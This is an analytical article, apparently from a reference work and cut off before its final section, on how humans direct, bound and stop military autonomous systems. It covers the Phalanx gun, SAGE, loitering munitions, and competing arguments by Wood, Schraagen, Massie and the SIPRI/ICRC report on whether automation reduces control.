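# Human control of military autonomous systems: automation, autonomy and control in layers

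## What automation, autonomy and control mean in a military system

Human control of military autonomous systems concerns how people direct, limit and stop machines that carry out military tasks by themselves. These machines include weapons that select their own targets, planning tools, decision aids and the computer systems commanders use to run a force. Many armed forces hold that humans must stay in charge of all of them. Officers, engineers and lawyers have argued since the 1950s over what this requires, often using the same few words in different senses.

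The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on US warships, illustrates most of those words. It is the last defence against anti-ship missiles that have got past everything else. According to *MK 15* (2021), a US Navy fact file, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages these missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It fires at missiles and aircraft at 4,500 rounds a minute, which empties its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text for US Navy fire controlmen, describes two modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat, shows a "recommend fire" indication and waits for the operator to fire. In automatic mode, the program identifies the threat and fires without anyone's approval, though the operator can break off the engagement with a manual override. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw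 the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch the gun over to its algorithm. By his count, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

When the Phalanx gun is in automatic mode, no person picks the target or the moment of firing. People chose to install the gun, wrote the criteria its program uses to recognise a threat and switched it on, and one of them can still stop it. Whether this amounts to control depends on how control is defined. A workable definition is a person's ability to set a system's aims and permitted actions, and to change or stop the system in time to matter. Acting in time is difficult with the Phalanx because less than a minute passes between the first detection of an anti-ship missile and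 its engagement, and an override is useful only to the extent that the operator can see and judge what is happening in that interval.

An engagement is a single use of force against a target. Bounds are the limits people set before or during a mission: its area and duration, the types of target, the number of engagements, and the conditions for stopping. The automatic Phalanx works within narrow bounds because it fires only at short range and only at objects that behave as if they are attacking the ship.

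### Automatic, automated and autonomous systems

Automation means that a machine carries out a task that a person would otherwise do. A task can be automated no matter who set its goal. Autonomy is a system's freedom to choose its own actions within limits, without input from a person each time. Engineers often use the two words more narrowly, for increasing degrees of complexity, with "automatic" as the lowest.

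Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, distinguishes automatic, automated and autonomous systems. An automatic system, such as simple traffic lights or railway signals, has few inputs, each within a known range, and a fixed output for every combination of input and internal state. An automated system takes in far more data and may respond to the history of its inputs, but its designers understand what every input means and know in advance how the outputs follow. When something unexpected happens, it commonly shuts down or hands control back to a person, as an autopilot does. An autonomous system works with inputs that its designers did not foresee, and they cannot fully predict what it will do. The difference matters for control because a tester with unlimited time could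 check every case of an automated system, but no one can test an autonomous system exhaustively or completely prove it correct, so the people who authorise its use know less about what they are authorising.

Nobody has found a sharp line between these classes. Pilling places robot vacuum cleaners somewhere between automatic and automated, depending on their programming. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System instructs pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and it does so without human help. Pilling concedes that it could be called autonomous, but he classes it as automated because its designers can specify which data lead to which instruction. He also admits that it is convenient to keep the word "autonomous" for systems that engineers do not yet know how to build on demand. By that criterion, an unaltered system could change class because engineers came to understand it better. Large systems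 also contain smaller systems of every class, much as animals leave some responses to reflex.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined autonomy by the mission instead. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a vocabulary that a NIST working group originally compiled for a US Army robotics programme, defines a system as fully autonomous when it "accomplishes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention" while adapting to conditions. Even full autonomy therefore presupposes that someone assigned the mission and set its scope. The entry for autonomy itself refers to goals assigned by a human operator or received from another system. Below full autonomy, the vocabulary lists semi-autonomous operation, in which the machine acts alone between human interventions; teleoperation, in which an operator steers from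 a distance using sensor feedback; and remote control, in which the operator sees the machine directly. The vocabulary covers unmanned vehicles and sensors but excludes missiles, rockets and their submunitions, so it needs adjustment before it can be applied to weapons.

In *Machines Do Not Think!*, Haider (2012), a lieutenant colonel at a NATO-affiliated air power centre, objected to this technical usage. He pointed out that a car's navigation device meets the NIST definition, since it takes a destination and replans around traffic jams unaided, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous. The public understands the word in Immanuel Kant's sense, in which an autonomous being gives itself its own moral law. Every existing machine stays within rules that people gave it, so Haider would call all of them automated. He is right that none of them makes its own law, but his test would put a thermostat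 in the same class as an aircraft that replans its own route, and the difference between those matters a good deal to whoever supervises them.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, finds that the existing literature on weapons seems to call a weapon autonomous when it can operate free from human influence and involvement. An autonomous weapon in that sense is beyond human control by definition. In Huang's vocabulary, an autonomous machine always has a goal that came from outside it. Neither definition establishes whether people actually control a given machine.

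The terms "automation" and "autonomy" are still used loosely. The Australian Air and Space Power Centre (2025) describes the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft built in Australia, as semi-autonomous, but in the heading it sums up the present state of such aircraft as "Automation, not Terminator".

### Three dimensions of autonomy

The US National Academies' *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) placed "increasingly autonomous" systems on a spectrum that starts with today's autopilots. Newman's *Coming to Terms* (2021) rejected levels of autonomy, arguing that a person or machine performs a task either autonomously or under supervision. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the spectrum describes how capable a machine is, while Newman's distinction concerns whether anyone supervises it on a particular task.

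Scharre (2015), a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that people use "autonomy" for three independent things. These are the task handed to the machine, the relation between human and machine while the machine performs it, and the sophistication of the machine's decisions. His comparison of a toaster with a mine shows why the task matters. Both use very simple switches and run without a human once set, but a mistake by the mine kills someone, while a mistake by the toaster only burns the bread.

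Switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic changes only the human-machine relation, since the gun has the same software and the same missile to stop. The reverse case matters just as much for planning and command. Engineers can make a machine's reasoning far more sophisticated without giving it any new tasks. For example, a better planning tool may still send every plan to a staff officer.

The task dimension can be divided further. Pilling borrows two terms for weapons from Finn. Firing autonomy is the ability to open fire without referring to a human, and target selection autonomy is the freedom to choose targets that fit a broad description. A missile that recognises a target its operator has already chosen may have firing autonomy without target selection autonomy.

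For the human-machine relation the usual image is a loop: the machine senses, works out a response, acts and senses again.

- A human is *in the loop* when the machine stops before each engagement and waits for approval, as the Phalanx does in manual mode.
- A human is *on the loop* when the machine proceeds unless someone who is watching stops it, as in automatic mode.
- A human is *off the loop*, or out of it, when nobody has any part in what the system does after activation.

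These positions describe where a person sits but do not guarantee that the person exercises judgment. For example, an operator who approves every recommendation within a second is still formally in the loop. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias.

Scharre concludes that asking when machines will reach "full autonomy" is meaningless, because no system will perform every military task, and even a system that has lost communications operates within limits that people set. He prefers to ask whether a system has enough autonomy for its job. By 2015, Global Hawk surveillance aircraft were steering themselves from point to point while people assigned their tasks and made the decisions about the mission.

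### Command, control and delegation

Military writers seldom mention control without command. In the Australian doctrine that Pilling quotes, command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment. It includes planning, the use of resources, and responsibility for subordinates' health, morale and discipline. Control is a narrower authority over part of a subordinate organisation's activities, and a commander may delegate it. Both are rights, whereas control over a machine is an ability, and someone can have the right without the ability or the ability without the right. For example, a ship's captain has full authority over a launched missile but no means of recalling it. A technician who can cut a gun's power may have no authority to do so.

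Pilling's review also includes definitions by Pigeau and McCann that separate command from control more sharply. They define command as the creative expression of human will needed to accomplish a mission, and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable it and to manage risk. On this view, an automatic firing mode belongs to control because it is one of the arrangements a commander makes, and no machine exercises command. Yet Pilling expects command systems eventually to plan and execute whole segments of operations and to assign tasks to units. Such a machine would do much of a commander's work without holding a commander's legal position, which is one reason the subject extends beyond weapons.

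Commanders have always delegated. They give a subordinate the right to make certain decisions within stated limits, but keep the responsibility and the power to withdraw that right. *The autonomy paradox*, an article in Armed Forces Journal (2011), notes that even humans are not completely autonomous in a military setting, since they answer to a chain of command and act under rules of engagement. Pilling likewise calls semi-autonomous operation the normal state of human affairs. A commander abandons a decision, rather than delegating it, if they let a machine make it without limits, with nobody answerable for the result, or with no thought of how to take the decision back.

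The sources agree that people remain responsible for what a machine does. The Armed Forces Journal article accepts that people can give up levels of decision-making to a machine, but not that they can escape responsibility for what it then does. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes it a principle that responsibility for the use of force can never pass to a machine, because the law of war binds persons. Yet a commander may be fully responsible for an attack that no one was able to stop. The two most common policy standards try to close this gap between responsibility and the ability to prevent an attack. Meaningful human control, which the organisation Article 36 proposed in 2013, requires substantive human involvement in an attack. US Defense Department Directive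 3000.09 sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may take different forms for different systems and situations.

### From SAGE to unsupervised munitions

These questions are older than modern artificial intelligence. Japanese suicide attacks on the US fleet off Okinawa in 1945, and then the prospect of atomic bombers over American cities, persuaded the US military that air defence required processing information faster than people could. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, entered service in the late 1950s. As Work recounts for CNAS, its computers combined reports from radars around the edge of the continent into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences were in range. At first, the operators gave the order to engage. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units without a person in between.

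The navy began its own smaller version, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956. Seymour Cray drew up the initial computer design in 1957, and the system, which merged radar, sonar and communications data aboard ship, began operating in the early 1960s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*. Many of its intended users were hostile. David Boslaugh, a retired navy captain, used their complaint as the title of his history of the project, *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*. In its opening, which MetaFilter's *3 immature techs* (2015) reproduces, officers due to command new guided missile frigates in 1962 come to the project office and say they will take their ships to sea but will not turn the system on. They objected both to a computer that would fire their nuclear-tipped missiles and to one that would tell them what to do. The second objection concerned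 decision support and would remain even if a human pressed every button. A later chapter, *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*, says that in May 1961 most of the system's potential customers did not want it.

Within twenty years the navy was installing Phalanx, a gun that could fire by itself. It combined functions that separate systems had usually performed, from search to cease-fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The navy tested it successfully aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and installed it on USS Coral Sea in 1980. The army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis air defence systems followed in the same decade. Both had an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators and a way to return quickly to human control. A land-based version of Phalanx later guarded bases in Iraq, where it had made more than 100 intercepts by 2010, according to Grant's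 *The Autonomy Question* (2014).

All these defences leave a person on the loop, but homing munitions, which are even older, do not. Fido, an American torpedo first used in combat in May 1943, used hydrophones to detect German submarines and steered itself towards the sound. A modern radar-homing missile works on the same principle. In Horowitz's account to Schneider, a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile. After some distance, its seeker turns on, finds a radar and guides the missile into it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the seeker cannot detect whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

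Other munitions also choose among targets. The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack a vehicle. Work calculates that in-the-loop control would need 40 operators, each with a few seconds to judge one warhead's target. US policy classes such a munition as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group of targets, even though the warheads attack without further human approval after release. Scharre uses the same word for machines that stop and wait for a person. Two writers who agree that a weapon is semi-autonomous may therefore disagree about whether anyone can still stop it.

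When no one is watching a weapon, control depends on its bounds. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, could release a torpedo at a submarine without human approval, but it lay in deep water, ignored surface ships and responded only to particular sounds, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System had much wider bounds. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged that the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the area and length of the search. A data link would have let a human intervene, but it would have added cost and created a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

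Writers who accept this history still draw opposite conclusions from it, and they disagree on three questions. The first is whether automating a task gives up control over it or moves control to an earlier moment, when people choose the goal and the bounds. The second is whether a force needs humans in charge to be militarily useful, or would fight as well without them and keep them only for legal and moral reasons. The third is whether control can be divided by time frame, the interval within which a decision must be made. If it can, a force might work in layers of decision-making, each taking goals and bounds from the slower layer above and reporting back to it. Machines would act within the layers, and humans would exercise control between them.

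## The view that automating a task does not give up control of it

On this view, how much a machine does is separate from how much a person controls, and a military force can increase both at once. The argument has three steps.

1. Control is the power to determine the ends and limits of an activity, and to revise them.
2. A machine that reliably pursues the ends people give it, within the limits they give it, carries out their decisions in places and at speeds they could not manage in person. It therefore extends their power.
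3. So a system can do more by itself while its commander controls more.

A staff officer planning supply runs by hand may have time to compare only three routes before the trucks leave. A program can do nearly all of that work, checking thousands of routes against the officer's limits on fuel, road width and exposure to fire. The officer can then change a limit, see how that affects the routes available and choose again before the deadline. Although the machine does more of the task, the result depends more closely on what the officer wants. The argument shows only that automation can have this effect, and it does not apply if the program ignores one of the limits or if nobody can change them in time.

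The effect of automation on human attention also supports this view. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US Defense Department, Alberts (2017) points out that automation reduces human involvement only in the decisions the machine takes over. People can then put the effort they save into other decisions, which he counts among automation's most significant benefits. But he thinks someone must still follow the automated task closely enough to take back parts of it.

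### Delegated decisions and decision rights

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, says in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorised person or machine, which may then act "within specific boundaries". Like Pilling, the Board distinguishes automated systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which put together different courses of action and choose among them. By the Board's definition, a machine can have wide freedom over means while people still choose the ends, because someone has to authorise the machine and set its boundaries.

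An earlier report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), tried to reassure military leaders who imagined computers taking uncontrolled action. It stated that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and that the software embodies the designed limits on what the computer may decide. But that supervision may cover only part of a system's operation. For example, someone supervises the launch of a radar-homing missile but not its flight. Programmers set the limits in the software, perhaps years earlier, and a commander controls those limits only to the extent that he or she knows what they are and can change them. The same report warned that commanders do not understand the trade-offs of adding autonomy to a mission well, and that unintended consequences can follow.

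The Board's definition can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Autonomy and the Future Force*, Massie (2016), a British air force officer then on exchange at US Air Force headquarters, took it to mean that using autonomy tests one's "willingness to relinquish control". Yet he also held that the bounds people place on a machine determine how much autonomy it has. A subordinate who nears a bound asks a superior for guidance, and Massie considered supervision inherent in any command relationship, with people or machines.

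Much of this disagreement is over words. Massie uses "control" for direct input, as when a flying instructor gives a novice student one instruction after another, and "command" for giving an order and letting a trusted subordinate carry it out. In his terms, a commander who delegates moves from control to command. Both sides agree that the commander no longer makes the individual decision, but defenders of delegation argue that the commander can still control the task that includes it.

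Alberts treats both automation and autonomy as ways of delegating decision rights, meaning the rights to make particular decisions within an organisation. The autonomy of a person or machine depends on which decisions it may make and whether anyone can override them. An override can change the degree of autonomy during an operation, as when the operator of a Phalanx gun breaks off an automatic engagement. At the top of Alberts's scale, which he calls full autonomy, there is no override.

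On this account, the number of automated decisions is a poor measure of the control people have given up. Alberts distinguishes simple decisions, in which the options are already defined, from complex ones, in which the decision-maker must first generate the options. A machine can handle a very large number of simple decisions fairly easily. A pilot gives up less control to a fuel system that switches between tanks a thousand times in a flight than to a program that decides once, before take-off, where the aircraft should go.

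Alberts writes that the consequences of delegating decision rights to machines are not well understood, and that automation may constrain commanders in ways they have not recognised. He also reports, from case studies and anecdotal evidence, that commanders and their staffs usually believe their chosen way of running an operation is working as intended when a different one is in use. If that is right, a document that assigns the final decision to a commander is weak evidence that the commander makes it.

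### Weapons control statuses

Armed forces already control human gunners without approving each shot. An air defence commander sets each unit's weapons control status according to its mission, the threat and the surroundings. Will Thibeau, who directs a military project at the Claremont Institute, a US think tank, defines the three statuses in an opinion piece for Blaze Media (2026).

- Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
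- Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

The statuses differ mainly in what a unit may do about an aircraft it has not identified. The unit must leave the aircraft alone under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free. A commander can therefore change how units treat every unidentified aircraft with a single order.

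Thibeau wants the US military to state as doctrine that autonomous weapons operate under the same statuses, and that the permissive ones apply only where targets are easy to tell from civilians. He would allow weapons tight or weapons free against warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where he assumes civilian traffic is minimal. He would impose weapons hold in central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, and have a human authorise each engagement. That is stricter than his own definition of weapons hold, which lets a unit defend itself without an order. Anyone adapting the statuses to machines would have to decide whether a machine has a right of self-defence and whom it may defend.

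Thibeau answers doubts about whether commanders would set the right status by arguing that the country already trusts them to set it for human crews, and that a commander who chooses weapons free for a machine is just as answerable for the result. But the same status can give a machine more latitude than a crew. Soldiers under weapons free might not fire at what looks like an airliner on a scheduled route, even if nobody has positively identified it as friendly. A machine would hold fire only if someone had foreseen that case and written a test for it. A status that works for people therefore needs more limits to give a commander the same control over a machine.

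### Bounded autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the concluding chapter of a book on the responsible use of military AI, Schraagen argues that every autonomous system is bounded. He borrows the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that human rationality is bounded. Real problems are too large for the mind to solve completely, so people build a simplified model of their situation and act rationally within it. Schraagen holds that machines likewise act autonomously only within a simplified model of their surroundings.

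Schraagen compares this with a demanding definition by Kaber, under which an autonomous agent can keep functioning in its environment, work without help from others, and set its own goals and strategy. Kaber classes a machine that can't set its own goals and strategy as automated. No current weapon meets this definition of autonomy, and Schraagen objects that the word would then be of little use, while the weapons would be just as lethal. He prefers to say that a machine can have each of these abilities to a limited extent.

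In Schraagen's scheme, platform autonomy is a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets by itself. Mission autonomy covers what the weapon should do and within which constraints, and despite its name, it belongs to humans. They exercise it through design, testing, target planning and the commander's orders, which can involve hundreds of people. For example, a commander orders a task, software may help draw up a plan, and the commander adjusts or approves the plan before it is transferred to a drone. The drone then has platform autonomy within limits that people have already set. Schraagen concludes that autonomous weapons are compatible with human control, with that control exercised before activation.

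Eggert, another contributor to the book, objects that control before activation does not show that control after activation is unnecessary. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later selects the individuals, and it may be unclear why it attacked one person and not another. Schraagen replies that weapons beyond human control after activation are rare. His main example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area searching for radars and dives into the one it finds. He sees no reason to want control over it in flight unless one distrusts its target criteria or the way its makers tested it. He adds that if a weapon chose targets for reasons nobody understood, testing should have revealed this, and commanders should not use it.

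Schraagen's reply answers part of the objection. Even with sound criteria and thorough tests, a system could attack the radar on a school roof without malfunctioning, when a person watching might have called off the attack. The reply also depends heavily on testing, and elsewhere in the chapter he explains why testing falls short. Trials take place in more orderly conditions than war, and a slightly different camera angle can give an image-recognition system input that its training did not cover. He describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use a system that another country developed and tested. That country's experts say they have evaluated it thoroughly, but the commander cannot be certain that their test conditions resemble the battlefield.

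### Wood's case for weapons off the loop

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, gives the most developed defence of weapons that nobody can stop. He argues from five premises that a weapon can be off the loop and still under meaningful human control.

1. Machines are not agents. They execute processes, so the decisions behind what they do belong to people.
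2. A person who supervises a machine does not necessarily control it. An operator may press the firing button without understanding the machine or the situation.
3. Supervision is not necessary for control either. People accept that soldiers control long-range artillery, anti-tank mines and missiles that guide themselves after launch, although nobody can direct those weapons at the moment they strike.
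4. Before release, people can restrict what an autonomous weapon could possibly do through its hardware, the time and place of its use, and the criteria by which it recognises a target.
5. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do under those restrictions, it extends their will.

Wood concludes that a lack of control is not in itself a reason to forbid off-the-loop weapons. He illustrates the restrictions with an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites and use it in farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers have gone home. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before an attack, raise the confidence threshold or load a list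 of markings the weapon must never strike. Following Sean Welsh, Wood places these choices in the policy loop, where people define the rules the weapon follows. The weapon executes those rules in the firing loop. Wood holds that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

Wood rejects the claim that humans must exercise control at the time of an attack, or over every individual attack. He attributes it to campaigners such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, and regards it as a disguised ban. Taken literally, it would rule out defences that ships and vehicles have used for decades, as well as munitions that scatter many warheads, like the CBU-105. Wood's argument against this claim succeeds, because anyone who holds it must either condemn much ordinary artillery or explain why a shell in flight is acceptable but an autonomous weapon in flight is not.

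Wood also challenges a more philosophical standard, proposed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and its actions can be traced to someone with a proper moral understanding. They doubt that autonomous weapons can meet the first condition. Wood responds with the example of an office thermostat. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, there is a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. It does what its owner set it to do, and an owner who forgets the colleague has failed morally without losing control of the thermostat. The example shows that a person can control a device that does not understand moral reasons. It does not show that a weapon without that ability is acceptable, because the thermostat's owner knows who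 is coming and could have adjusted the setting, while the user of a weapon may not know who will enter its path.

Wood's argument does not rule out several narrower objections. Someone could accept his argument and still hold that people should keep the power to stop a weapon wherever this is feasible, or wherever conditions may change between release and attack. Wood says he is not making a positive case for off-the-loop weapons, and that other ethical and legal principles may forbid particular types or uses. He also assumes that the people who use these weapons act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field.

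His idea of control is also underdeveloped in places. He says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, though not of where each bullet lands, and is using that control negligently. Later he says that meaningful control requires the ability to foresee the outcomes reasonably well. The second account is more useful to a commander, who needs to control a weapon's effects as well as have a weapon that works.

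### A shell, a missile and a patrol drone

Much of Wood's argument depends on comparisons with older weapons, but he gives no accuracy figures for any of those weapons. The table compares how three typical weapons work. The patrol drone searches an area for a type of target and attacks without an operator's approval, but an operator can call it back through a data link.

| | Unguided shell | Homing missile | Patrol drone with a data link |
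|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The commander or gun crew chooses a point to hit | The operator chooses a particular target | The commander chooses a type of target |
| Who sets the bounds | The crew, through the choice of shell and aim point | The operator, through the direction and moment of launch; the designers, through the seeker | The commander, through the area, duration and target list; the designers, through the recognition software |
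| How predictable the effect is | High for place and time, within the scatter of the gun; nobody checks who is there on impact | High for the type of object, lower if a similar object is nearby | Moderate for the type of object; low for the individual target, place and moment |
| Whether anyone can recall it | No | Usually not | Yes, while the link works and someone is watching |

No machine makes decisions about the shell after it leaves the barrel, but the crew can do nothing if a bus stops at the aim point while the shell is in the air. The missile's seeker can correct for a moving target, so its operator is more likely to hit the intended vehicle than a gunner firing at where the vehicle is expected to be. The drone relies most on software, but it is the only one of the three that people can call back. Replacing the drone with artillery would make the attack less automated, but it would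 not give the commander more control in every respect.

More software does not guarantee more control either. Without a data link to the drone, the commander cannot recall it, just as he cannot recall the shell, and he still does not know what it will hit, where or when. This matters more for a drone that searches for hours than for a shell that lands within a minute or two, because the situation on the ground has more time to change.

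The comparison also counts against Schraagen's conclusion that the distinction between guided missiles and loitering munitions is superficial. His reason is that people program the target parameters of both. They do, but the missile's operator has a particular target in view and can judge what surrounds it, whereas the commander of a loitering munition has only a description of targets the munition has not yet found. The operator and the commander therefore know different things when they commit to an attack, however well the designers set the parameters.

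A machine can reduce human control even if it controls no weapon. Wood distinguishes weapons that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will, and his main example of the latter is software that recommends targets. The software cannot attack anything, and a human always makes the final choice. But if staff come to trust its recommendations more than their own judgment, they approve what it proposes and, on Wood's account, have no meaningful control. Someone who sends out an autonomous weapon has to think in advance about targets, bystanders and limits, while someone who receives a recommendation can start from the machine's answer. Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this loss of control, and he presents his distinction as a first sketch. It still shows that human approval at the end of a process is a poor measure of control.

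### Reliability, bounds and revocation

The delegation argument holds only if the machine behaves reliably, people can state its limits, and they can actually take back what they delegated.

The Defense Science Board asked for reliability during use as well as at the design stage. After deployment, people or other machines must be able to tell whether a system is still working within its competence, and to act if it is not. An off-the-loop weapon has no human to do either, so it would have to monitor itself or depend on another machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* observed that the Board had not examined catastrophic failures in any depth. The Board's 2012 task force had gone somewhat further, warning about brittle designs that work well in the situations their makers expected but fail in others, with results that include friendly-fire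 deaths.

Where targets are fixed and well mapped, planners can do much of the checking in advance. Schraagen cites Cummings, who argues that for moving or newly appearing targets, a weapon should have to be certified through rigorous tests showing that it performs better than humans would in similar circumstances. Nobody can say in general how many tests are enough, but Schraagen suggests that the number and variety of test scenarios should rise with the risk.

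Some bounds are easier than others to state in terms a machine can check. A machine can check an area or a time limit with a position receiver and a clock. It cannot check directly whether something is an enemy tank, so Wood's weapon tests for a heavy, loud object of a certain shape. Nobody has found a way to measure whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. Wood leaves that judgment to the commander, who picks a time and place in which the crude test is reliable. This works in open desert but helps little in a street where tanks and bulldozers stand side by side.

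Specifying goals for planning tools is similarly difficult. Staff officers can give a tool limits on fuel and aircraft, but a commander may realize that a limit is missing only after seeing a plan that breaks it, such as one with a route past a hospital that nobody thought to exclude. The commander can then add the limit before anyone acts on the plan, but only if they read the plan carefully.

The power to revoke the delegation requires someone who is watching, has enough information to judge, and can get an order through in time. With an off-the-loop weapon, people can revoke it only before release or before the next mission. This is still useful, since a force can ground all its drones after one bad strike, but the force cannot stop a strike already under way.

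Wood's case differs here from the argument at the start of this section, in which control includes the power to revise ends and limits. If two identical drones have the same orders but only one has a working data link, the commander has more control over that one. Sending out the other therefore gives up some control, even if the commander has good reasons to do so and remains fully responsible. The delegation argument shows that automating a task need not reduce control, but it does not extend to removing the means of recall.

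For systems that learn, reliability is the weakest of the three conditions. Many systems learn only during development, after which their makers freeze the software and test it. The results hold for the test conditions, but perhaps not for a different battlefield. A system that keeps learning in the field gradually becomes different from the one its makers tested. Schraagen expects commanders to reject such weapons as unpredictable, and Wood has to exclude them because his argument requires users to foresee what a weapon will do.

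People can still limit a learning system from outside. A small fuel tank limits its range whatever it has learned, and a timer that the learning software cannot alter can shut it down. These measures control where and for how long the system operates, but not which objects inside the area it treats as targets, because that depends on the recognition software, which is itself changing. An operator with a working override would also have trouble knowing when to use it, because they could no longer reliably predict what the system was about to do from its past behaviour.

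## The view that control is lost as more is automated

Massie claimed that using autonomy tests one's "willingness to relinquish control", and he based this on the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy. Defenders of delegation emphasise the boundaries in that definition, which people set, while Massie emphasises the delegation. A machine that has the right to make a decision makes it without outside intervention. A commander who keeps stepping in has not really delegated the decision, so delegating it means giving up control within the boundaries.

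Massie meant this as encouragement for the US Air Force to use more autonomy. He expected that to bring "less control and more observation", and closed with the British general Graeme Lamb's phrase "in command, but out of control". A remotely piloted Reaper drone is at the bottom of his scale, with no autonomy, because it only responds to its operator's inputs. A firewall that defends a computer network by itself is at the top. How far up the scale a commander should go depends on how predictable the surroundings are. Massie would let a Patriot battery fire by itself into a cleared area, but he expected most tasks near an enemy who reacts to still need close supervision.

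Critics of autonomous weapons agree with Massie about what commanders give up, but think it is too much. They argue that controlling force requires knowing what one is about to attack, and that a person who activates a weapon that finds its own targets knows only what kind of thing it will look for. Someone may monitor the weapon and intervene, but people are poor at monitoring machines, and they get worse as the machines become more reliable. Each time people hand over another task, they therefore lose some knowledge and some of their ability to compensate for losing it.

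### Distance in time, space and understanding

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), traces the loss of control to what triggers the weapon. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target and the moment, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a stored description of what it may attack. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. People still make decisions, but autonomy distances those decisions from their effects.

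Distance in time is the interval between activation and attack, which may last for hours or even months. Facts that the user relied on can change in that time. A house that enemy troops use as a base is a lawful target, but it may stop being one when they leave, and a family may move back in. Landmines are an extreme case because nobody can supervise them. Boulanin and colleagues count them among the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. Armies tried to control the surroundings instead, with warning signs and fences, but these did not protect civilians effectively, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Wood uses anti-tank mines as an example of a weapon that soldiers control without supervising it, but the history of anti-personnel mines shows that such control may do little to protect someone who walks past years later.

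Distance in space is uncertainty about where in its area of operation the weapon will strike. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting munition that Schraagen discusses, can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours. In that time, an enemy crew may drive a mobile radar from open country to a site beside a school or hospital. This uncertainty differs from the user's physical distance from the target. A drone pilot on another continent may be watching the vehicle they are about to hit, while a soldier who launches a loitering munition from the next valley may not know which village it will strike.

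Distance in understanding is the user's inability to foresee what the weapon will do and why. It tends to grow with the length of the mission and the size of the area. Machine learning can increase it, because even the designers may be unable to explain how the software reaches an output. Testers have used deliberately misleading images to make recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A trained soldier would be very unlikely to make those mistakes, so a commander's experience of how soldiers err is a poor guide to how such a machine will err.

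Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes how software can mistake civilian behaviour for hostile behaviour without malfunctioning. Software trained on cities may reliably flag certain behaviour there as hostile, but also flag it in the countryside, where it is ordinary civilian life. Filler blames the person who relied on the software's certification without considering the context. Boulanin and colleagues worry that such a person may not feel responsible, and use the term "moral buffer" for users' tendency to shift responsibility for the consequences onto the machine.

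Even an artillery crew cannot be sure who will be at the aim point when the shell lands, and Boulanin and colleagues accept that the confusion of war affects every weapon. They are concerned with how much autonomy adds to that confusion. Users can reduce this addition by shortening the mission, narrowing the area and the types of target, keeping civilians away, or supervising the weapon as it operates. The argument from distance therefore supports a narrower claim than some of its advocates make, which is that control falls as a weapon gains freedom over target, time and place. Automating a drone's fuel pumps or take-off does not add distance of this kind.

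### Three roles for people in an attack

Scholars who have tried to define meaningful human control derive three roles for people from the law and ethics of war. They argue that weapons must not take over any of these roles.

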